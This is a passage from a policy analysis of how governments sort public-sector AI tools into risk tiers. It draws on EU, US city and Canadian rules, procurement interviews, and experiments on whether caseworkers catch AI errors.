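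The gap is weak evidence about European law because the raters classified sentences rather than AI systems and did not have to find out how anyone used a product. They also came from the same institution. Before the main exercise, they coded 21 of the requirements, discussed their differences and revised the instructions, repeating this until kappa passed 0.61. Those 21 were part of the final 87, so the raters had already discussed about a quarter of the material. Even so, agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for AI-specific risk, the category that required the most judgment, and highest, at 0.73, for documentation.

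The practice rounds are the most useful part for anyone who writes tier criteria. Before publishing a policy, a government could give several officials the same 20 system descriptions, compare the tiers they chose, rewrite the wording that caused disagreements and try again. Few drafters seem to do this. Canada's change to the word "recommend" came only after officials had misread it for years.

### Asking a language model

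If people disagree about a system's tier, an agency might let software choose it. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 339 short scenarios, each intended to fit a particular tier, and a second model classify them with access to the relevant articles. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a tier's systems the model found with the share of its labels for that tier that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

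| Tier | Scenarios | Share found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk (transparency duties) | 84 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 0.45 |

The model missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk scenarios. Its worst errors overstated risk. It recognised fewer than a third of the minimal-risk systems and apparently labelled most of the others limited-risk. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act, which never explicitly defines the boundary between those two tiers.

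The second model was fairly small, so stronger ones would probably score higher. The scenarios are a bigger limitation. A model wrote them to match a label, and the researchers acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate them. Each scenario also states the system's purpose outright. Even with a flawless classifier, two county managers with the same benefits tool could get different answers if one typed "summarises documents for staff" and the other typed "produces the summary on which staff decide claims".

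### Definitions and worked examples

The Siemens findings suggest that officials need examples more than they need the text of the law. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems, with reasons for each step, and the Commission's guidelines are a start toward one.

Borderline examples help most. California's three are all clear-cut. OPM's hiring appendix is better because it pairs each use with the circumstances that would change its classification. A European equivalent might classify one summarising tool as preparatory if staff still read the file and as high-risk if they do not. If the tool also rates the claimant, it would be high-risk either way.

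The evidence that examples improve classifications is still indirect, because it shows only that people open and like them. A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could randomly give half of a group of officials the bare criteria and the other half the criteria with examples, then ask everyone to classify the same 20 systems. They could compare the two halves on how often officials agreed with one another and how accurate they were, as judged by a panel of lawyers. Examples could conceivably increase agreement without improving accuracy, if officials copied whichever example looked most familiar.

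### Public bodies and the Dutch audit

The Act subjects low classifications to more outside checking than the American or Californian rules do. A national authority can examine a system that its provider has declared not high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to evade the rules. The threat of a fine is weaker for a public body that builds its own tools, since each member state decides how far fines apply to its public authorities.

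The public will see less than legislators originally intended. A provider that relies on an exception must register the system in an EU database, and the original Act also required a short summary of its reasons. The 2026 amendments removed the summary, so the provider only has to name the exception it is claiming. The European Parliament and Council argue that this cuts costs without lowering protection, because the provider must still write a full assessment and national authorities can ask for it. But a claimant or journalist will get even less information than the two-sentence justifications that HHS publishes. Many police and border systems will be registered in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

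A Dutch audit gives an early indication of how public bodies might behave. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the national government's spending and performance, reported finding 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only about 5 percent of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a lower risk tier, because a higher one brings more requirements.

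The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so a missing assessment was not a breach of the Act. An incentive also does not prove that anyone acted on it. The figures are still more informative than California's first inventory, because the auditors asked about all AI systems, not only those that officials considered high-risk. They suggest that in many offices the first problem is that nobody has gone through the questions, which better definitions would not solve.

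When an agency buys a system, the vendor's classification also determines the agency's duties. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of Annex III high-risk systems. The amendments should make this easier, since the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire and agencies can refer to their existing data protection assessments. But if the vendor has claimed an exception, the agency doesn't have to do this assessment, and it may never check whether its own caseworkers still read the files.

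## City purchasing staff and the quick look

American cities buy most of their AI, and city staff usually have to work out for themselves how risky a product is. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked people to describe a typical AI purchase and what made it difficult. They also checked the answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates.

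Interviews are a good way to study how these decisions get made, because much of the process is unwritten custom. They cannot show how often the decisions are wrong, since nobody reassessed the products. The sample also leans towards large cities, which the researchers reached through their own contacts. Sixteen of the 19 people interviewed worked in technology or innovation departments and none worked in a police or housing department, so the study mostly reflects the reviewers' views.

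Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical benefits tool now offers it to a city housing office for summarising applications for emergency rent assistance. Several employees will decide how closely anyone reviews the tool.

### Noticing that it is AI

Staff can apply AI rules to a tool only if someone recognises it as AI. One interviewee told Johnson and colleagues that the city had "never purchased anything AI related", although the interviewee's coworkers knew it had.

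The *AI Handbook* (2024) from the City of San José, California, gives purchasing staff three questions for checking whether a product uses AI. Does the product turn data into predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions? Does it help people decide, or decide for them? Does the vendor advertise it with words like "personalized" or "adaptive"? A yes to any of them is enough. A purchasing officer can answer the third question from a brochure, but the answer then depends on how the vendor chose to advertise. If the rent tool's vendor advertises only "faster case files", the officer has to decide whether a summary counts as an insight under the first question. The city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) also requires the Finance Department to ask bidders whether their products use AI.

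Neither check helps much when vendors add AI to software already under contract. Interviewees described this happening, and six had struggled to switch such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. San José can review a product again after an update, but only if someone notices the update.

### Price as an older risk tier

Cities let employees make small purchases at their own discretion, often with a city-issued card, and require a formal process only above a set price. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. In effect, cities were sorting purchases into risk tiers long before they bought AI, but they were guarding against wasted public money. A $40 monthly AI subscription poses almost no financial risk, even if staff use it to summarise every application for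 rent assistance in the city.

One technology leader said the city's departments could buy what they liked below the threshold, and the technology office often could not see those purchases until afterwards. An employee there had used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

Donations can also avoid the usual purchasing process, as when Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

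Whether the housing office could buy the rent tool without a review would depend on the city. One city in the study centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, including donations. Another had built its AI review into its online purchasing system, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" that it would catch any AI. Few of the seven cities had such centralised systems.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. That is plausible, given how many AI tools are free or cheap, but 19 interviews cannot establish how many purchases are made that way, and some of the cities did not know what their own departments had bought.

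### Approved by tomorrow

Three of the seven cities had a separate AI review, run by technology staff, which employees started by filling in a form or opening a ticket. Some reviewers began by sorting requests into high and low risk. One said that, with very limited capacity, they had to decide whether a system needed a lot of their time or was one "we can just do a really quick look at". Another said the message to a colleague with a low-risk request was "I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!"

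The tier determines which safeguards apply and, as Lipsky's account of rationed time would predict, how reviewers spend their hours. In one city, a high-risk label meant further assessment, extra reporting, rules for using the tool and regular monitoring, so a low tier saves time for both the reviewer and the buyer. The reviewer also has to decide which tools deserve a careful look before looking at them carefully.

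Staffing could affect which risk tier a tool is assigned. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week for AI requests and receives ten in one week, and that a quick look takes half an hour and a full review takes 15 hours. Quick looks at all ten take five hours, which leaves time for one full review. If three of the tools deserve a full review, the reviewer must let a backlog build, cut reviews short, or find reasons to call two of the tools low-risk.

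Johnson and colleagues do not report anyone lowering a tier to save time, though few people would volunteer that in an interview. A city could check how often the quick look is wrong by giving a full review to one randomly chosen low-risk approval each month. Even a dozen results a year would be some evidence, which the interviews can't provide.

In San José, the City Digital Privacy Officer sorts AI systems into three risk tiers. The officer considers whether people can opt out of the system and how severe the harm could be, including how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. The rent tool resembles at least one of the city's examples for each tier.

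| Tier | Closest match in San José's handbook | Argument for putting the rent tool there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Software that builds a "comprehensive profile of a client" from data that staff enter | The tool only gathers what is already in the file |
| Medium | A model that evaluates loan applications, with loan officers making the decision | The summary influences a financial decision that a person makes |
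| High | Automated distribution of social benefits, and systems that people cannot opt out of | Applicants cannot refuse the summary, and busy staff may simply follow it |

The City of San José tells its staff that choosing a risk tier takes discretion. Its handbook gives the example of a chatbot that tells residents how to apply for welfare, which could be medium or high risk depending on the context. When the tier is unclear, the rule of thumb is to choose the higher one. This is sensible, but it helps only officers who notice the ambiguity, and an officer who stops at the low-risk example won't.

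Elsewhere in California, San Diego County lists a similar product, Eleos, as having "no significant impact". Eleos helps clinicians dictate and summarise notes. That label may well be right if clinicians check each note while they still remember the appointment, but it would be harder to defend if other staff later relied on unchecked notes.

Training might make the sorting more consistent, but reviewers have little time for it either. A Paragon Fellowship project for San José produced a risk matrix that adds up points, much like Canada's questionnaire, and a five-minute presentation to teach the city's IT analysts about AI risk during their monthly cybersecurity training.

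### Whose answers go on the form

If the rent tool gets a full review in San José, the housing office completes an impact assessment form. The office has to describe, for example, what could go wrong if the system is inaccurate and how residents could appeal an error. The vendor completes an AI FactSheet covering the training data, test results, bias and the conditions in which the product performs poorly. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then approve or reject the proposal.

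These forms normally come after the sorting, though, and City of San José rules require the impact assessment only for medium- and high-risk proposals. The initial tier therefore depends largely on how the housing office describes the tool it wants to buy.

That description may come from the vendor. According to Johnson and colleagues, sales demonstrations strongly influenced what city staff believed about AI products, and vendors did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give people false answers, because the subject never came up with the vendor.

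The vendor's information can also change the tier. San José treats known accuracy figures as a sign of low risk and missing documentation about personal data as a sign of high risk, so a vendor that refuses to answer should end up with its product in a higher tier. In Canada, officials who do not know an answer choose the lowest-scoring option. San José's approach gives vendors a better incentive to answer, provided that someone asks them before choosing the tier.

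Interviewees who asked vendors for information often did not get it. Vendors cited intellectual property, and some refused to say how accuracy varied between demographic groups or whether they would train their models on city data. The figures that vendors did provide were hard to judge. A privacy manager wondered how her department could tell whether a reported score was good, and staff could not easily compare products because vendors tested them on their own data.

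The outcome of a review depended on the reviewer's authority. In one city, where council policy required AI reviews, the reviewer rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. In many of the cities, the risk assessment had no immediate consequence.

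### Asking vendors together

A single city has little power over a large software company, so San José formed the GovAI Coalition. It began with about 50 public agencies in November 2023 (Andrews, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, 2026) and had more than 800 members by September 2025 (Axios, *What SF can learn from San Jose's AI deployment*, 2025). In April 2026 the city council approved its move to an independent non-profit.

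The coalition shares the FactSheet and a standard contract addendum in which vendors agree to terms such as fixing AI incidents and letting the city monitor performance. Most cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. The coalition also keeps a registry of completed FactSheets, which had more than 50 entries according to a presentation published by the National Academies. A small city's purchasing officer can look up a product there without having to persuade the vendor to answer.

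These templates make the questions more uniform, but two cities could still read the same FactSheet and assign different risk tiers, because the coalition deliberately lets each city decide how much risk to tolerate. The templates also don't help when an employee buys a tool with a city card, because nobody negotiates a contract.

### Two city inventories

San Francisco passed an AI inventory law in December 2024, partly because its technology department did not generally know which AI products other departments used. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), departments must answer 22 questions about each product, including any they borrowed or received as a gift, which purchasing rules can miss. The supervisors expected vendors to answer the first 16 questions. Departments would answer the rest themselves, including how the product could affect the public's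 rights and what risks it poses.

San Francisco first published the results, which it calls preliminary, in January 2026 (City and County of San Francisco, *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, 2025). By August the inventory contained 43 tools from eight departments, Piedmont Exedra reported. In an opinion article for The Voice of San Francisco, Shum Preston, a former state justice department spokesman, counted 18 from Public Health, 12 from Public Utilities and six from the police. More than 40 departments had reported nothing, including Planning and Building Inspection.

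The law obliges department heads to report tools, so it is not quite right that reporting was voluntary, as Preston concluded. The city's chief information officer said there was "no gavel to bang on the table", and the penalty is mild. If someone complains about a missing tool and the department does not correct the omission within 30 days, the department head may eventually have to explain it at a public hearing.

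San Francisco's inventory has no risk tiers, so AI uses are separated largely by whether departments must report them. Departments need not report AI that they use solely for internal administration, such as transcription or document organisation, as long as it does not affect rights or departmental decisions. The housing office could plausibly treat its rent summaries as internal paperwork and leave them out. Preston suspects that this exemption explains why the inventory omits Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which the city gave to 30,000 employees. Yet any of them could ask Copilot to summarise an application, which would no longer be a purely internal use.

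KPBS reported in June 2026 that San José had also recently released its first inventory, but the city's privacy office had kept one since January 2023, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024). San José adds products to the inventory after approving them and commits to publishing the department's form and the vendor's FactSheet with them, so readers should be able to check the reasoning behind an entry. The city does not appear to have published a count of its systems by tier, which would show how often the quick look ends in a low-risk label.

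### The cost of reviewing everything

Reviewing every product equally may not be safer than relying on a quick look. Since 2019, San Francisco has taken a similar approach to surveillance technology, requiring the same approval process for every technology the law covers. A device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy. The police owned 22 of them, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

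The auditors recommended exploring a tiered system like San José's, which sends only high-risk surveillance uses to the city council. But San José also had four full-time employees and one part-timer on its privacy and AI team, while San Francisco had one person administering its law, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tiers. More staff might have cleared much of San Francisco's backlog without tiers. Still, with the staff it had, the city spent effort on harmless devices while some of the most intrusive ones went without a policy.

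Reviewers are also under pressure to approve tools that their colleagues want. In a San Francisco pilot, 75 percent of participants saved an average of five hours a week with AI, according to Piedmont Exedra. San José announced in *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) that it was looking for a tool for 7,000 employees. A reviewer who delays such a tool for a month gives up a lot of staff time, some of which would go to serving residents.

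Passing more decisions to elected officials would not necessarily improve those decisions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. Officials have had several years to learn since then, but a purchasing office could not count on its council to catch a mistake.

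General-purpose assistants make sorting by risk at the point of purchase even harder, because the same product can correct a memo's grammar or summarise a rent application. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) label staff uses of generative AI as low, medium or high risk. Once the city has approved an assistant, the employee using it is best placed to notice that the risk has changed.

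## Caseworkers and human review

Many tools stay in a lower tier because someone will check what they produce. This is the reasoning in OPM's hiring memo and that of the first manager in the invented benefits example. Human review is one of several safeguards in the upper tier, but in the lower tier it may be the only one, and it is the reason the others don't apply. If caseworkers stop checking, the tool is in the wrong tier, even though nobody has changed the software or the form.

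Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check or overrule the software, is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Researchers have tested how well people do this job in several public services, and the results vary widely.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

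*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely.

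Green argues that people mostly lack the ability these policies assume. In studies of "automation bias", people, including experts, defer to software even when they have information that contradicts it. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Overruling the software does not guarantee a better decision either. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explaining the software's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more.

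Green also objects that a human reviewer gives the agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief later did the same, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had put an error-prone system into use.

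Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would instead require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval. Requiring all this for every summarising tool would be a heavy burden. A lighter version could require evidence only when an agency cites human review as its reason for choosing the lower tier.

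### When staff caught the errors

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, although a worker could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

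For some time, a fault made the live system read some records as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Because the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The study analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

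The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of all reports both before and after its launch, but among reports that met the mandatory threshold, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. But they did not follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their judgment was often right. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

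Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They showed some resistance to the mistaken scores, but many families with inflated scores were still investigated. Some of those investigations were no doubt justified, since the "true" score is only the model's estimate from complete records.

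De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had access to county records showing history that the tool had missed, and they had time to check them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. Green mentions the study only briefly, as an exception, but it is also useful because it identifies conditions that an agency could check before relying on a reviewer.

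### When staff could not tell

Most of those conditions were missing from a recent experiment in Los Angeles, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for food assistance. These caseworkers do not decide who is eligible, but they have to understand the rules. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly chose 31 to work alone and showed the other 94 a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They wrote the suggestions into the test in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

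| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Average share of questions they got right |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The suggestions helped on average, even when the chatbot was mediocre, but caseworkers were bad at catching its mistakes. On the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone answered 38 percent correctly, while those who saw a wrong suggestion answered 18.5 percent correctly. On the four easy questions in this group, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75 to 30 percent, so it misled many people who would probably have got the answer right by themselves.

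The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. With the better chatbots, they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

An office could reasonably adopt such a chatbot because it raises accuracy, but expecting staff to catch its mistakes is not a good reason to put it in a lower risk tier.

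The test was harsher than real work in one respect, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Caseworkers with the policy manual open might have caught more errors. But the test was quite realistic in how little time and attention participants gave each question. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 seconds without, and 37 percent of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those people in the main results because real caseworkers also have many demands on their attention. Caseworkers may also use chatbots less in practice than in the experiment. In a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, usage tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

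### Useful tools influence decisions

In Douglas County, Colorado, by contrast, staff almost ignored the software. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed recordings of caseworker teams discussing 207 reports of child maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a risk score, which they viewed only after reaching a provisional decision. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes.

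The score changed only two decisions. When it matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. When it fell in the middle of the range, the caseworkers found it uninformative, and one called such scores "useless". When it differed from their view, they usually explained the difference away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past. They did not always know what the tool took into account. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. The caseworkers may have been more careful because they knew that researchers were recording them. Results may also differ in other counties.

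Under the federal test, the Douglas County score was not a principal basis for these decisions, so a lower tier would have been accurate. But it is hard to see why a county would pay for a tool that plays so small a part. Green makes a similar point about a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

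In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial that gave child protection workers algorithmic support in deciding which cases to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 percent lower than when workers decided alone. That is a strong argument for using such tools, but they can only produce a result like this by affecting what staff decide. An agency that credits a tool with better outcomes will therefore struggle to argue that the tool does not materially influence decisions.

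A summarising tool can save time without changing any outcome. Whether it does so safely depends on where the saved time comes from.

### Twenty minutes or two

In a hypothetical example, two offices buy the same benefits tool and receive 1,000 claims each. Reading a file without the tool takes 30 minutes. In 50 of each office's files, the tool's summary leaves out a document that should decide the claim, such as a scanned hospital letter. Caseworkers in the first office have 20 minutes per file, so they read the summary and then go through the originals. Caseworkers in the second office have two minutes, enough to read the summary and glance at the application form.

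| | 20 minutes per file | 2 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 333 hours | 33 hours |
| Time saved compared with no tool | 167 hours | 467 hours |
| Missing documents that staff notice | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Claims decided without the key document | 5 | 45 |

As with OPM's hiring form, the two offices could submit identical paperwork, but only the first would deserve the lower tier. The second office's tool also appears to perform much better because it saves nearly three times as many hours.

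The 45 and the 5 are assumptions, but the direction is plausible. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too heavily on software. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes how heavy workloads and compressed information could weaken a welfare reviewer's independent judgment while leaving their formal authority intact. It tested the idea with AI agents in place of caseworkers, so it does not measure how real staff behave.

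The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils for a study of AI transcription tools (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that some spent a few minutes checking the tools' output while others spent hours, and that nobody yet knows how much checking is enough. The social workers still take full responsibility for the result.

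Agencies can also improve review without giving caseworkers more time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services should check their AI, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer. In the invented example, the tool could print "2 of 14 documents could not be read" at the top of each summary. Caseworkers with two minutes would then notice many of the missing letters, but they would still miss a letter that the tool had read and misunderstood.

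An agency could also measure its reviewers directly by planting one error in each of 50 closed-file summaries, mixing them with 50 accurate ones, and counting how many errors caseworkers found at their normal pace. Allegheny County accidentally ran a similar experiment. Staff who knew about the test would probably be more careful, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than an average. Even so, an office that caught 5 of 50 would learn that its reason for choosing the lower tier was false.

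### When there are too few reviewers

Staff cuts can remove the human reviewer after an agency has chosen a system's risk tier. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will reported that the department had lost both staff and contract support. Rojas wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to do the work and report back.

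Rojas was speaking about IT and security, not food assistance or farm loans. He would give the agents "minimal privileges" and let them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, isolated them well and had a good risk management framework. He also called for national rules on AI. His approach is a serious alternative to human review for some technical tasks, since monitoring software can detect when an agent exceeds its permissions.

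Network monitoring would work less well for decisions about people. If an agent left a hospital letter out of its summary of a claim, monitoring would not detect the mistake, because the agent would not have exceeded its permissions. Other officials at the conference were less ready to give up on human review. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop and compared using AI carelessly to handing a gun to a child.

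Budget cuts can weaken human review without triggering a reassessment of a system's risk tier. Canada requires a new assessment when a system's functions or scope change, but halving a department's caseworkers changes neither, nor does replacing experienced staff with people who have never worked without the tool. When a classification depends on human review, agencies could specify how many minutes per file it assumes and let it lapse when the office can no longer provide them.

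### One assistant, many uses

As the city cases suggested, approving a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot leaves each employee to judge the risk of a particular use. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", which she noticed because she read it. The interviewee who told the story said that otherwise the client might not have received the right care plan.

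The social worker decided that the task was suitable for AI, she was the only person who checked the result, and she could have used Copilot without telling anyone. She handled it well, but a policy that relies on employees' own judgment works only if they recognise a high-risk use while it is happening.

Surveys suggest that many public employees don't know the rules they would need to apply. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. Most used generative AI, but far fewer said their organisation had adopted AI.

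| | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The gap between the columns suggests that much of this use never went through a purchasing or classification process. It does not measure rule-breaking, since an employer may allow staff to use ChatGPT without formally adopting it.

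Only 8 percent of British respondents had heard of the government's framework for using generative AI, more than a year after its publication. A quarter of EU respondents had heard of the AI Act. Some respondents who knew of neither may have known their own office's rules, which they were not asked about by name, but more than half of all respondents said there was not enough guidance. Frontline workers were at least as likely as their colleagues to use generative AI but less likely to know about the guidelines.

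Most of the reported uses sound harmless. More than 70 percent of users wrote emails with generative AI, and tasks involving direct work with the public were the least common. But more than half used it to read, review or edit documents, a category that could cover a canteen notice or a care assessment.

Esnaashari and colleagues recruited participants through an online panel that probably attracts people who are comfortable with technology, and they did not adjust the results to match each country's workforce. Actual use in early 2025 may have been lower than the survey found. Awareness of the guidelines may have been lower too, because people sometimes claim to know a document they have only vaguely heard of.

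Evidence about deliberate rule-breaking is less specific to government. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use of it. If public employees behave similarly, an agency's inventory will miss many uses, and supervisors will not know which documents to check more carefully.

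Esnaashari and colleagues recommend passing on the rules through supervisors, who know the rules better than other staff do, and attaching guidance to the tools themselves. The US State Department now teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools to use and how not to use them, according to Will. An approved assistant could also prompt employees, whenever they upload a client's file, to indicate whether the use will help decide something about that person. If they answer yes, the tool could display the rules for high-risk use and log the entry, so the agency could count such uses. This would not help with employees who paste the file into a personal account.
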